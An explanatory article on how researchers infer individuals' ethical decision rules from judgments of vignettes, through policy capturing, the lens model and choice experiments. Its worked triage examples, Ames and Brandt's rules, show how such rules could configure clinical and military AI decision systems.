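# Eliciting and Representing Individual Ethical Decision Policies for AI Systems

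## What is an ethical decision policy, and why record one for an AI system?

An ethical decision policy is the rule by which a person turns the morally relevant facts of a case into a judgment or choice, such as which patient to treat first or when to withdraw life support. Few people could write down their own rule, so psychologists, sociologists and economists have developed ways to infer it from a person's answers to many cases. In the 2020s, medical researchers and the US military began putting these inferred rules into software.

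Suppose two emergency doctors, Ames and Brandt, are setting up a triage assistant, a program that reads patients' notes and orders the queue. Both say they want it to be fair. They test it on a man of 82 with a failing heart and a woman of 30 with a serious infection. The man is getting worse by the hour, but treatment will probably extend his life by only months. The woman can wait a little longer, but has perhaps fifty years to lose. The doctors agree on the medical facts, but Ames puts the man first because he believes the sickest patient should have priority, while Brandt puts the woman first because she stands to gain the most. According to *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), health professionals often disagree on triage because they attach different importance to urgency, overall benefit (which favours younger patients) and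 the cost to society.

Invented numbers can make the disagreement exact. Suppose the man scores 9 out of 10 for urgency and 3 for expected benefit, while the woman scores 6 and 9. If Ames counts urgency three times as heavily as benefit, the man gets 3 × 9 + 3 = 30 points and the woman 3 × 6 + 9 = 27. If Brandt counts the two equally, the man gets 12 and the woman 15. Urgency and benefit are *case features*, properties that vary between cases (psychologists call them cues, economists attributes). The multipliers are *weights*, which measure how much a change in one feature affects the doctor's judgment. The *decision policy* is the whole rule, including the features, the weights and how the doctor combines them. If a researcher writes the two sets of notes and sets the features deliberately, each set is called a *vignette*.

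Adding up points gives a *compensatory rule*, under which a high score on one feature can make up for a low score on another. Under this rule, if the woman's urgency rose from 6 to 8, Ames too would see her first, even though the man would still be the more urgent case. But Ames may instead always take the most urgent patient and consider benefit only to break ties, in which case no amount of benefit could move the woman ahead. Both rules put the original pair in the same order, so finding out which one Ames uses takes many cases, with the features varied systematically.

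### Stated principles, fitted rules and conduct

Asking Ames and Brandt for their principles would have been quicker, but both would have said "fairness". More detailed questions about principles do not necessarily help. In *The four principles*, Page (2012) had 94 first-year psychology students in Queensland compare six principles of medical ethics in pairs, and computed from the answers how much weight each student gave to each principle. Avoiding harm had the highest average weight, at 0.25, against 0.12 to 0.16 for the others. The students also rated how ethical an action was in each of four dilemmas, including a blood transfusion for the child of Jehovah's Witnesses. None of the 24 correlations between a principle's weight and a dilemma's rating was significant, and the largest had an absolute value of 0.17. Four ratings per student is weak evidence, and Page points out that the weights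 varied little, which makes any correlation harder to find. Still, these results give no reason to expect that a system configured with the students' stated weights would match their judgments.

Professionals show a similar gap. In *Risk assessment and decision making about in-labour transfer from rural maternity care*, Cheyne, Tucker and colleagues (2012) studied when Scottish midwives and obstetricians would move a woman in labour from a midwife-led unit to a hospital with obstetricians. In interviews, the clinicians mentioned the baby's condition and the progress of labour, but also the woman's wishes, the weather, their own workload and the attitude of staff at the receiving hospital. The team then built vignettes from five clinical and five non-clinical features and gave them to 122 midwives and 12 obstetricians. The non-clinical features accounted for only about 4% of the variance in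 their judgments. The clinicians may have overestimated how much the weather sways them, or bad weather may count for more in a real decision than when it appears on a form as a "level of concern" between 0 and 100.

People do have some awareness of their own rules, though. In their review of this research tradition, *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, Dhami and Mumpower (2018) report that participants in early studies could not accurately state their weights, but later participants were quite good at picking out their own policy from among others.

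A rule that fits a person's vignette judgments may not describe what they do at work. Cheyne and colleagues chose maternity units partly by their recorded transfer rates. Among remote units, midwives from high-transfer units chose to transfer in 59% of the vignettes, and midwives from low-transfer units in 60%. Among stand-alone units nearer a hospital, midwives from high-transfer units did choose to transfer more often, in 51% of the vignettes compared with 43%. The remote midwives' answers didn't reflect the difference in their units' records, but this doesn't show that the vignettes were wrong, because real units see different patients.

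Institutional rules can also change how people decide. In surveys about scarce intensive-care beds, laypeople and nursing students tend to favour nurses and parents of young children, and to give lower priority to patients who seem partly to blame for their illness. *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice*, which observed a triage simulation, found no role for such considerations. When somebody brought one up, the participants immediately replied that the guidelines prohibit it. The surveys and the simulation involved different people, so the effects of training and setting are hard to separate. But a doctor who privately favours parents and obeys a guideline against doing so has one policy on a questionnaire and another on the ward, and someone has to choose which one the software should copy.

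### Where an operator's values enter the system

An *operator* is anyone who sets up an AI system, supervises it or acts on its output. Ames, Brandt and the nurse who reads the assistant's list are all operators. Their values can influence decisions at several points, some of which look purely technical.

The threshold is the least conspicuous. Suppose the assistant estimates the probability *p* that a patient needs emergency care, and a missed emergency is β times as bad as an unnecessary referral. If an unnecessary referral counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 1 − *p* from sending the patient to the emergency department and β*p* from not sending them. Referral is therefore the better choice once *p* exceeds 1/(1 + β). This threshold is 50% for an operator who thinks the two errors are equally bad, about 17% for one who thinks a missed emergency is five times as bad, and about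 9% for one who thinks it is ten times as bad. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same formula to decisions about whether to keep a deceased donor's kidney in the usual priority sequence. In its main results, wrongly taking a kidney out of the sequence counts as half as bad as wrongly leaving one in, which gives a threshold of two-thirds.

So a cut-off of one half needs justifying like any other. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) finds it well motivated when the two errors do equal harm, and notes that panels writing clinical guidelines generally recommend a different one. Thresholds also explain much of the disagreement among the Scottish midwives. They weighed the case features in much the same way, yet one midwife in a remote unit would have transferred 25% of the women and another in the same group 93%. Cheyne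 and colleagues attribute this to personal tolerance of risk. A record of the weights alone would have made those two midwives look almost the same. Under *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for software that coordinates clinical care, the person in charge of a care pathway sets the threshold by balancing the burden of alerts against the harm of misses, and the chosen value is recorded with the reasons for it.

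Priority rules determine who comes before whom, which is what Ames and Brandt disagreed about. An operator can also exclude a feature from the ranking, as the intensive-care guidelines did with parenthood.

A sentence of instruction may be enough to change a language model's ethical decisions. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a model choosing whether to first treat an injured thief or the less badly injured person who had tried to stop the theft. Without added instructions, the model chose the thief because the thief's injuries were more severe. Under a prompt that set a high value on moral desert, it chose the other patient, citing that person's greater "moral merit". In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave models explicit cost ratios for emergency triage, which state how many times worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral. They started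 from an earlier test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service reportedly running on GPT-5-mini, caught only 48% of emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of the other patients. When they gave GPT-5-mini a ratio of five or ten, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50% with no increase in needless referrals. Other models followed the ratios less closely. Some small models hardly changed their decisions when run without step-by-step reasoning, and Claude models shifted in the right direction but less than instructed. Models given no ratio still weighed one error against the other, and their default cost ratios differed widely across models and settings.

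Labels on data carry values too. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) warn that training data encode individual and societal values, which may become fixed in the model. The triage study shows how much labels can depend on a definition. Its main analysis counted 64 of 576 cases as emergencies. It left out 384 "edge" cases, in which physicians saw an urgent problem but were unsure about immediate emergency care. A second analysis, on a larger set, counted such cases as emergencies, for a total of 640 of 1,248. Yamin and colleagues used these labels to grade models rather than to train them, but a model trained on either set would learn that set's threshold for an emergency.

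The last person involved is the one who accepts or overrides the advice. If the nurse at midnight routinely moves the young patients up, the department is following the nurse's policy, whatever Ames and Brandt configured. European law will require some human involvement of this kind. Osborne Clarke's legal briefing *Life Sciences and Healthcare* reports that draft EU guidelines on high-risk AI expressly cite a system that prioritises emergency-department patients, and that the high-risk obligations include human oversight. Those rules apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to the EEAS's EU announcement *Artificial Intelligence*.

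### Three purposes, three standards of measurement

One reason to record decision policies is to describe how people differ. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 US physicians the same 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically defensible options. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. The team used the choices to estimate how much weight each physician gave to autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. It did the same for twelve language models, and four of them were further from the pooled physician profile than 95% of the individual physicians were. Those four gave autonomy 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the pooled physicians. Comparisons like this could inform labels that disclose the priorities built into clinical AI tools. The University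 of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes a proposal for such labels from a group led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School.

For this purpose, everyone must judge the same cases, and the measurement must be precise enough to tell one person from another. Chandak and colleagues could statistically distinguish a physician's four weights from equal weights in only 11 of 25 instances, so fifty either-or answers per person may be too few. Sorting people into groups takes less data. *Who Gets the Last Bed?*, an Australian choice experiment on intensive-care beds in a pandemic, found three classes of respondent, one of which showed no apparent strategy.

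A second purpose is to show professionals how their colleagues would decide. *BAIT* (ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues, 2021) introduced a decision-support technique for this, and *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the continuation or withdrawal of life support. A doctor enters the patient's features, and the system displays the percentage of peers it expects to continue treatment, to try one more week, or to withdraw. The group of doctors surveyed must resemble the profession, but the system doesn't need an accurate rule for each of them, because individual quirks can average out. Thoral and colleagues invited 75 intensive-care doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals, and 36 completed the experiment. The percentages can also be ambiguous, since 60% for withdrawal might come from colleagues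 who are all torn or from two groups that disagree but are each quite sure.

The most demanding purpose of recording a policy is to make an AI system decide as one particular person would. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme with a similar aim, In the Moment, in *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). The programme concerns decisions, such as battlefield triage, on which trusted experts disagree and no right answer exists. DARPA planned to measure key attributes of trusted human decision-makers and align an algorithm with them. Triage professionals would then review sets of decisions, without being told who or what had made each set, and say which decision-maker they would delegate to.

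DARPA took its inspiration from medical imaging, where an algorithm's outline of a tumour can pass if it falls within the range of outlines that experts draw. That standard suits a system meant to be as good as an expert, but it is too lenient for one meant to stand in for Brandt, because the two doctors gave opposite answers that both fall within the range of expert opinion. A stand-in needs a rule that predicts Brandt's choices in new cases and still predicts them a month later. Brandt would also have to be willing to rely on it, and resembling Brandt may not be enough for that, since DARPA (2025) was still looking for the attributes that predict trust.

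### Origins

The psychological side of this work goes back to Egon Brunswik, who studied perception. Brunswik held that an organism infers what it cannot observe directly from several cues, none of them fully reliable, and he pictured the process as a lens gathering scattered rays. In 1955 Kenneth Hammond, a former student, applied the lens model to clinical judgment, treating the clinician as "an instrument to be understood in terms of a probability model". In one study ten clinicians estimated patients' intelligence from inkblot tests, and Hammond could compare the weights they gave the cues with the weights that actually predicted IQ. In another, clinicians judged how patients had responded to surgical anaesthesia. No outcome measure was available, so Hammond compared the clinicians' fitted rules with each other. Ethical cases resemble the anaesthesia study because they have no set of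 correct answers to compare judgments with. The version of the model that leaves out the environment, as the anaesthesia study did, became the most widely used, under the names policy capturing and judgment analysis, although Dhami and Mumpower note an objection from within the tradition that it is not truly Brunswikian.

Sociologists independently began using systematically varied vignettes to study shared norms, in a method called the factorial survey that is associated with Peter Rossi. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* is a recent study of a similar kind, which varied patients' survival chances, age and other features to find out what the public considers fair. Economists contributed the choice experiment, in which people choose among options with varied features and a model estimates the probability of each choice. They usually aimed, as Thoral and colleagues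 point out, to predict the behaviour of large groups of consumers, citizens or patients, whereas Hammond's successors fitted a separate rule to each judge.

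## How does policy capturing recover a person's rule from judgments of cases?

Anyone who knows Ames's weights can work out which patient Ames would see first. Policy capturing does the reverse, inferring the weights from Ames's judgments. Ames rates a few dozen invented patients, and a researcher looks for the weights that come closest to reproducing those ratings. The researcher fits Brandt's ratings separately, so each doctor gets their own rule rather than a departmental average.

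### Designing the cases

Researchers choose the features first, because a feature that never varies across the cases can't get a weight. They usually draw the features from practitioners. Dhami and Mumpower illustrate the method with a study of how 81 British judges decided on bail. The researchers read legal guidelines and training material, interviewed judges and observed hearings, and arrived at nine features, such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's ties to the community. In the Scottish maternity study, Cheyne and colleagues had 20 midwives and four obstetricians recall particular cases, including a clear transfer, a grey-area case and a decision they later thought mistaken. The interviewers asked what information the clinician had used but avoided asking why, because that invites self-justification. The clinicians described 160 cases, which the team condensed into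 ten features.

Each feature then needs levels that people can tell apart. Zacher, Dirkers and colleagues (2017), in *Age-Differential Effects of Job Characteristics on Job Attraction*, studied what makes a job appealing to workers of different ages. Before the main study, they had 20 people rate descriptions of low, medium and high autonomy, variety and other job characteristics to check that the three levels seemed different. The Scottish team found in its pilot that the word "risk" confused midwives, who associated it with clinical risk management, so the team replaced it with "level of concern".

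The range of the levels matters as much as the wording. Almost everyone will seem to give expected benefit little weight if it varies only between one and two extra years of life, but the same people will seem to care about it a great deal if it varies between one year and fifty. A weight describes how someone responds to the range in the study, so applying it to patients outside that range requires a further assumption.

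Researchers next combine the levels into cases. Three features with two levels each make eight combinations, few enough to use them all. Ten such features make 1,024, so researchers use a selection or, like the Scottish team, vary the levels at random. They want the features to vary independently, so that urgent patients are no more likely than others to be young or blameless. But unrestricted mixing also produces impossible patients, such as a 95-year-old with fifty years to gain. Cheyne and colleagues reviewed their vignettes to make sure the features were compatible. Deleting impossible cases introduces some correlation, since very old patients now always have little to gain, and researchers have to accept a little of it to keep the patients believable to doctors.

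Brunswik would have objected to this procedure because he wanted researchers to sample cases as they occur, including the correlations between their features, so that the results would apply to the situations people actually face. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, regret that many studies cite him and then ignore this principle. Even Hammond admitted that he sometimes departed from it, explaining that following it strictly would have left him "isolated and ostracized".

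The number of cases needed depends on the number of features. Cheyne and colleagues give a range of five to ten vignettes per feature, and usually no more than ten features, to keep the task bearable. Their own participants judged 72 vignettes, with 18 repeats to check reliability. Zacher and colleagues used 40 vignettes for four features. The bail study used 41 cases, but seven were duplicates and the researchers set aside another seven for testing. That left 27 cases to estimate nine weights, or three per weight.

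Participants see the cases in random order and rate each one, often from 0 to 100. Yes-or-no answers also work, but they carry less information, and the researcher then needs logistic regression, which models the probability of a yes.

### From ratings to weights

Suppose Ames rates the priority of eight patients, who differ in urgency (high or low), expected benefit (large or small), and whether they are partly to blame for their illness. The ratings are invented and include some scatter. The last column gives the ratings that Ames's fitted rule would produce.

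| Urgency | Benefit | Partly to blame? | Ames's rating | Fitted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | No | 89 | 87 |
| High | Large | Yes | 79 | 79 |
| High | Small | No | 65 | 73 |
| High | Small | Yes | 71 | 65 |
| Low | Large | No | 47 | 45 |
| Low | Large | Yes | 33 | 37 |
| Low | Small | No | 35 | 31 |
| Low | Small | Yes | 21 | 23 |

The four urgent patients have an average rating of 76 and the other four an average of 34. The weight of urgency is half the difference, 21, because it measures the distance from the midpoint to either level. Patients with a large benefit average 62 and those with a small one 48, which gives a weight of 7. Blameless patients average 59 and the others 51, for a weight of 4. Ames's overall average is 55, so the fitted rule is

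rating = 55 + 21 × urgency + 7 × benefit + 4 × blamelessness,

where each feature counts as +1 at its favourable level and −1 at the other. Comparing averages works here because the design is balanced. Two of the four urgent patients have a large benefit and two a small one, so benefit can't distort the comparison for urgency. With less tidy cases the researcher uses multiple regression, which picks the weights that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between actual and fitted ratings. On these eight patients it gives the same three weights.

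Ames's scores aren't perfectly consistent. Of the two urgent patients with little to gain, Ames gave 71 to the one who was partly to blame and 65 to the blameless one, the opposite of what we'd expect from someone who holds blame against people. Scatter like this limits what eight cases can establish. The 95% confidence interval for each weight extends about 6 points on either side of the estimate. Urgency clearly matters to Ames, with an interval from 15 to 27. The interval for blame runs from −2 to 10, so Ames may not care about blame at all. With 32 cases and the same amount of scatter, the interval for blame would shrink to roughly 2 to 6.

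People use rating scales differently, so researchers often divide each weight by the sum of the weights to get relative weights. Ames's relative weight for blame is one-eighth (4 out of 32). Other researchers report each feature's share of the explained variance, which depends on the squares of the weights and gives blame only 3%. The choice affects how important a feature appears. Cheyne and colleagues reported that non-clinical features accounted for about 4% of the variance. If the five features within each group had counted equally, the non-clinical features would have held about a sixth of the total weight.

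The correlation between a person's ratings and the fitted ratings, written *R*, measures *consistency*, or how closely the person follows the fitted rule. Ames's *R* of 0.98 overstates Ames's consistency, because a regression that fits four numbers to only eight ratings will follow some of the scatter as well as the rule. The same happens on a smaller scale in real studies. The Scottish clinicians had an average *R* of 0.81, and the standard adjustment for fitting ten weights to 72 cases lowers that to about 0.77.

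A better safeguard is to predict judgments of cases that weren't used to fit the rule. Hammond did this with the clinicians who estimated intelligence from inkblot tests. He fitted a rule to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients and used it to predict the same clinician's judgments of 39 others. The median correlation between prediction and judgment was 0.85, so the rules captured more than chance patterns in the first 39 patients. To test Ames's rule the same way, the researcher would write down predictions for new patients before Ames rated them.

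Correlated features make the weights less certain and can make them misleading. If urgency and benefit correlate at 0.9 across the cases, the margins of error on both weights are about 2.3 times as wide as with independent features. If the two always go together, regression cannot identify which one Ames is responding to.

Simpler ways of calculating weights have a worse problem, because they can give weight to features the person ignored. Yang and Thompson (2016), in *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, studied how 97 nurses and nursing students judged whether patients were at risk of acute deterioration. They took the absolute correlation between each vital sign and a nurse's judgments, and divided it by the sum of the absolute correlations for all five vital signs. With independent features, this gives the same relative weights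 as regression. But suppose only heart rate and breathing rate vary, with a correlation of 0.6, and a nurse looks only at breathing rate. Heart rate will still correlate with the nurse's judgments, and the formula will give it 0.6/1.6, or about 38% of the weight. Yang and Thompson drew their 25 cases from real patients, whose vital signs may well have deteriorated together, so their weights could partly reflect vital signs that the nurses ignored.

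### The lens model and the comparison of two people

The lens model puts two regressions side by side. In the inkblot study, one regression predicted a clinician's judgments from features of the inkblot responses, and the other predicted the patients' measured IQ from the same features. The lens model equation then breaks down the correlation *r* between the two series, here the clinician's accuracy:

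r = G·R₁·R₂ + C·√(1 − R₁²)·√(1 − R₂²)

*R*₁ is the correlation between IQ and its fitted values, so it measures how predictable IQ is from the features. *R*₂ is the clinician's consistency. *G* is the correlation between the two sets of fitted values, which is high if the clinician weights the features much as the best formula for IQ would. *C* is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, the parts of IQ and of the clinician's judgments that their regressions do not explain.

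The equation follows from splitting each series into a fitted part and a residual. Regression leaves each residual uncorrelated with every feature, and therefore with the fitted part of the other series, so the two series can be correlated only through their fitted parts or through their residuals. If both series have a standard deviation of 1, the fitted parts have standard deviations of *R*₁ and *R*₂, and the residuals have standard deviations of √(1 − *R*₁²) and √(1 − *R*₂²). Multiplying the correlation between the fitted parts by their two standard deviations, doing the same for the residuals, and adding the two products gives *r*.

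Triage priority has no equivalent of an IQ score, but the algebra works even if neither series is the truth, so Brandt's ratings can replace the IQ scores. *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm* (Dhami and Olsson, 2008) describes this version, in which *r* measures agreement, *G* measures how similar the two people's rules are, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ measure how consistently each person applies their own rule.

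If two doctors have identical rules (*G* = 1), each has a consistency of 0.8, and their residuals are unrelated (*C* = 0), their ratings will correlate at only 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They will disagree about many patients even though they hold the same values, which Dhami and Olsson call false disagreement.

Suppose instead that Brandt has weights of 14 for urgency, 14 for benefit and 4 for blamelessness. In the balanced design, Brandt's rule and Ames's have a *G* of 0.90, because both favour urgent patients with much to gain. If both doctors have a consistency of 0.8, their ratings correlate at 0.57. Inconsistency alone lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.64, and the difference in values lowers it by only another 0.07. A hospital would be badly wrong to blame the whole gap between the ratings on values, and just as wrong to dismiss the difference in values as small, because the two rules can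 still rank a dying man of 82 and a less urgent woman of 30 in opposite orders.

People with different rules can also agree by accident. If urgency and benefit had a correlation of 0.8, so that urgent patients usually had the most to gain, *G* for Ames and Brandt would rise from 0.90 to 0.99. Records from such a ward would barely distinguish them. The best argument for the artificial mix of cases that Brunswik disliked is that vignettes can include plenty of patients for whom urgency and benefit conflict, even if such patients are rare.

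The residuals may be related too. If both doctors respond to something the researcher didn't record, *C* will be positive. A value of 0.5 would raise the agreement between the doctors with identical rules from 0.64 to 0.82. Dhami and Olsson warn that *C* is hard to interpret, because it can also reflect differences between the rules that the regressions missed.

Discussion doesn't necessarily resolve false disagreement. In experiments that the psychologist Berndt Brehmer reviewed in 1976, pairs of people first learned different rules for the same kind of task and then had to reach joint judgments. Their rules became more alike, but conflict fell little because people abandoned their old rules faster than they mastered the new ones, and so became less consistent. Hammond and Brehmer developed an interactive computer program, POLICY, that let people express their rules, compare them and see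 how a change would affect the conflict. This kind of feedback helped reduce conflict faster.

### Separating facts from values in Denver

The vignettes gave Ames and Brandt the same facts. In a public dispute, people often also disagree about the facts, and each side may present its values as expertise. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point bullets, which the chief claimed were less likely to ricochet and better at stopping an armed person from firing back. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups, said the new bullets caused worse injuries. Both sides called on ballistics experts, and the hearings became a contest between particular bullets, with policy makers arguing about ballistics and the experts in effect making policy.

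Dhami and Mumpower recount that Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who published their study of the case in 1976, first learned from policy makers what mattered in a bullet: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each dimension. Hammond and Adelman gave the dimensions equal weights, combined them with the experts' ratings, and found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. The police and the city council both accepted it.

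The Denver case was easier, though, because the recommended bullet beat the old one on every dimension. Anyone who cared about any of those dimensions had reason to switch, whatever their weights. The weights do matter for Ames and Brandt, because each of their patients is ahead on one feature and behind on another. The Denver experts' ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were also almost perfectly correlated, so someone who cared only about the person being shot at would have ranked the bullets in nearly the same order as someone who cared only about bystanders.

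This division of labour still suits a triage assistant. Clinicians or a predictive model can estimate how urgent a case is and how much the patient stands to gain, while whoever is responsible for the queue sets the weights. If the two doctors order the patients differently, the hospital can check whether they disagree about the prognosis before concluding that they disagree about fairness.

### Replacing people with their own rules

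Where a correct answer exists, a formula fitted to a person's judgments often predicts it better than the person does. Psychologists call this replacement *bootstrapping*, a name it shares with an unrelated statistical technique. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled lens model results from 259 task settings in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. People's judgments correlated with the truth at 0.55 on average. Their rules matched the best rules for the tasks fairly well, with a mean *G* of 0.81, and their mean consistency was 0.80. Formulas with the same people's weights, applied without any scatter, would have reached 0.64. (The version published in 2008 covered 249 settings and put average accuracy at 0.56.)

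The formula applies the judge's weights with perfect consistency. In the lens model equation, this means setting the judge's consistency to 1 and dropping the term for the residuals, which leaves *G* times the predictability of the task. A person can beat the formula only by knowing something it leaves out, which would show up as a large *C*. At the average values in the meta-analysis, *C* would have to exceed about 0.35, but it averaged 0.05, and only 0.17 in settings with expert judges. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the formulas' accuracy from the equation, and they acknowledge that only a trial on new cases can really test it.

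A later meta-analysis by Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, supports the same conclusion. It covered 49 tasks from 31 studies and excluded studies in which people received feedback or could learn during the task. Earlier reviews had found that bootstrapping brought a slight gain, which varied a lot between studies. The estimated gain increased when Kaufmann and colleagues corrected for measurement error and other flaws in study design. Part of that increase is hypothetical because measurements in practice always contain some error.

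Robyn Dawes went further in a 1979 paper on "improper" linear models, whose weights are not chosen by finding the best statistical fit to the outcome. Bootstrapped rules are one kind. Even formulas that gave every feature the same weight often predicted outcomes better than experts did. Ames and Brandt's rules show how that can happen. They look quite different, yet their scores correlate at 0.90 because each feature changes the score in the same direction under both. Rough weights are therefore good enough for forecasting survival, but they may not be an accurate record of Ames's values, since a rule can predict ratings well and still have the wrong weights.

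None of this makes the fitted rule a better moral judge than Ames. We can check whether a formula or a doctor predicts survival better by seeing which patients survive, but no outcome can show whether urgency deserves three times the weight of benefit. Equal weights do little harm in forecasting, but giving urgency and benefit equal weight here would replace Ames's rule with Brandt's. The variation that the regression treats as noise may also reflect decisions Ames would defend. For example, Ames may have rated one patient higher because they had waited nine hours in pain, and waiting time wasn't among the features.

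A narrower claim, about predicting Ames, does carry over. Suppose Ames's consistency is 0.8 and the scatter is pure noise. Ames's ratings of the same patients on two different days will then correlate at 0.64, just like the ratings of two doctors with identical rules. The fitted rule, if its weights are accurate, will correlate with the second day's ratings at 0.8, so it will predict them better than the first day's ratings do. If the scatter instead reflects a steady concern that the rule leaves out, the two days' ratings will correlate at more than 0.64.

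In the Scottish study, the variation in judgments that the fitted rules don't explain looks like noise. The clinicians' ratings of repeated vignettes correlated at 0.59 on average, almost exactly the square of their adjusted consistency of 0.77. But a midwife has much more to respond to on a labour ward than in a vignette made up of ten levels of concern. Karelaia and Hogarth's figures suggest that people are more consistent when they are given the features' values. In tasks with more than three features, mean consistency was 0.83 when researchers supplied the values and 0.75 when people had to work them out.

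### From individual rules to types

With a rule for each person, researchers can compare members of a profession. Averages may hide much of the variation between them. Non-clinical features averaged about 4% for the Scottish clinicians, but individual figures ranged from under 1% to 14%. Hammond reported that some clinicians in the inkblot study relied on features that had no bearing on IQ, while others neglected useful ones.

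Yang and Thompson also found wide variation among individual nurses, and statistically significant differences between experienced nurses and students. In paper cases, the median relative weight given to consciousness level was 0.26 for experienced nurses and 0.24 for students, and the median for breathing rate was 0.25 and 0.28. Because the cases came from hospital records, the researchers could check whether each real patient had gone into intensive care, needed resuscitation or died. A model of those outcomes gave body temperature a relative weight of 0.05. The median participant's weight of 0.15 was too high by that standard, but no comparable model exists for how much blame ought to count.

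Some of the variation between nurses is probably noise, since each person's weights were estimated from only 25 yes-or-no answers in each format. A *multilevel model* is designed to handle this noise by analysing everybody's answers together and treating each person's weight as the group average plus a personal deviation. It pulls each estimate towards the average, and pulls less precise estimates more strongly. Suppose the average blame weight among emergency doctors is 1, and the doctors' true weights have a standard deviation of 1.5. Ames's estimate of 4, with a standard error of about 2.1, would move two-thirds of the way to the average, to 2. If it were based on 32 cases with the same scatter, it would move only one-third of the way, to 3.

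This adjustment reduces the average error across a group of doctors, so it makes sense for describing a profession. It is less suitable for software meant to stand in for Ames, because some of the weight now comes from Ames's colleagues. It could most distort the rules of doctors with the most unusual values, for whom a personal rule would make the biggest difference. The obvious remedy is to have those doctors judge more cases.

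A multilevel model can also relate people's weights to their other characteristics. Zacher and colleagues analysed 3,280 ratings of job attraction from 82 employees aged 19 to 65. Younger employees gave more weight than older ones to variety, feedback and a job's effects on other people, but the weight given to autonomy did not differ significantly with age. The researchers had expected older employees to care more about effects on other people. These ratings weren't ethical judgments, but the same analysis could test, for example, whether nurses with long experience in intensive care give less weight to blame.

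*Clustering* sorts people into types. Researchers at a US Air Force personnel laboratory developed an early version, known as JAN, in the 1960s. It starts with a separate equation for each judge, merges the two judges whose predictions lose the least accuracy when they share one, and repeats until the next merger would lose too much accuracy. A rule shared by Ames and Brandt would have weights of 17.5, 10.5 and 4, and would fail to explain about 5% of the variance in Ames's fitted ratings and 6% in Brandt's. A researcher who accepts losses of up to 10% would put the two doctors in one type, and a stricter one would report two, urgency-first and balanced.

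The number of types in a profession therefore depends partly on how much loss the researcher will tolerate. Noise also affects the number, because imprecise weights can form clusters by chance. A typology is more convincing if the same types reappear with new cases or participants. A map based on weights alone also omits the thresholds for action, which differed widely among the Scottish midwives.

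## How do choice experiments turn professionals' trade-offs into decision software?

Doctors decide whom to see first, whom to admit and when to stop treatment, but they seldom score their patients out of 100. A choice experiment asks them to make similar decisions about invented patients, and the researcher then looks for the weights that make those decisions most probable. BAIT, the software that shows doctors how their colleagues would probably decide, uses this method.

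### From choices to weights

The method is based on *random utility* theory. Each option has a score, or utility, for the person choosing, who picks the option with the higher score. The score is a weighted sum of the case features, as in policy capturing, plus a random term. The random term covers everything the researcher doesn't observe, from a lapse of attention to a consideration missing from the case.

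Ames's two patients from the triage queue show how this works. The man leads on urgency by 9 to 6, and the woman leads on expected benefit by 9 to 3. Suppose Ames's weights are 0.6 per point of urgency and 0.2 per point of benefit, the same three-to-one ratio as before. The man is then ahead by 0.6 × 3 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.6, and Ames will choose him unless the random parts favour the woman by more than that. If the random parts are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the probability of choosing option A over option B is

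P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−Σβ(A − B))),

where β is the weight of a feature, A − B is the difference between the options on that feature, and Σ adds up the results for all the features. This is the *logit* formula. It gives Ames a 65% chance of choosing the man. If Brandt has a weight of 0.4 for each feature, the woman is ahead by 1.2, and Brandt has only a 23% chance of choosing him. With three or more options, the probability of each is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all of them.

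The weights, or coefficients, are easiest to read as changes in odds. One more point of urgency multiplies the odds that Ames chooses the man by exp(0.6), or about 1.8. The ratio of two coefficients shows how much of one factor makes up for a point of the other. For Ames, one point of urgency makes up for three points of benefit.

The size of the coefficients also depends on how consistently a person answers. If both of Ames's weights doubled, the exchange rate would stay the same, but the chance of choosing the man would rise from 65% to 77%, because the random part would matter less. A doctor with larger coefficients may care more about the features, or may answer more consistently. Ratios of coefficients are safer to compare between people than the coefficients are.

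### What a forced choice gains and loses

A doctor who rates patients can give two of them the same score and avoid choosing between them. A forced choice prevents this, and also avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently. It suits decisions about scarce resources particularly well. In *Who Gets the Last Bed?*, 306 Australians imagined sitting on a panel with one intensive-care bed left and chose the more deserving patient in each of 14 pairs.

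A choice between two patients doesn't show whether the doctor found the case obvious or agonised over it, so researchers need more answers to estimate the weights as well as they could with that information. It also doesn't show the doctor's threshold for treatment, because a doctor who would admit both patients and one who would admit neither could both pick patient A. Bassford, Krucien and colleagues (2019), in *U.K. Intensivists’ Preferences for Patient Admission to ICU*, addressed the threshold problem by asking 303 intensive-care consultants three questions about each pair: would you admit A, would you admit B, and who should have priority?

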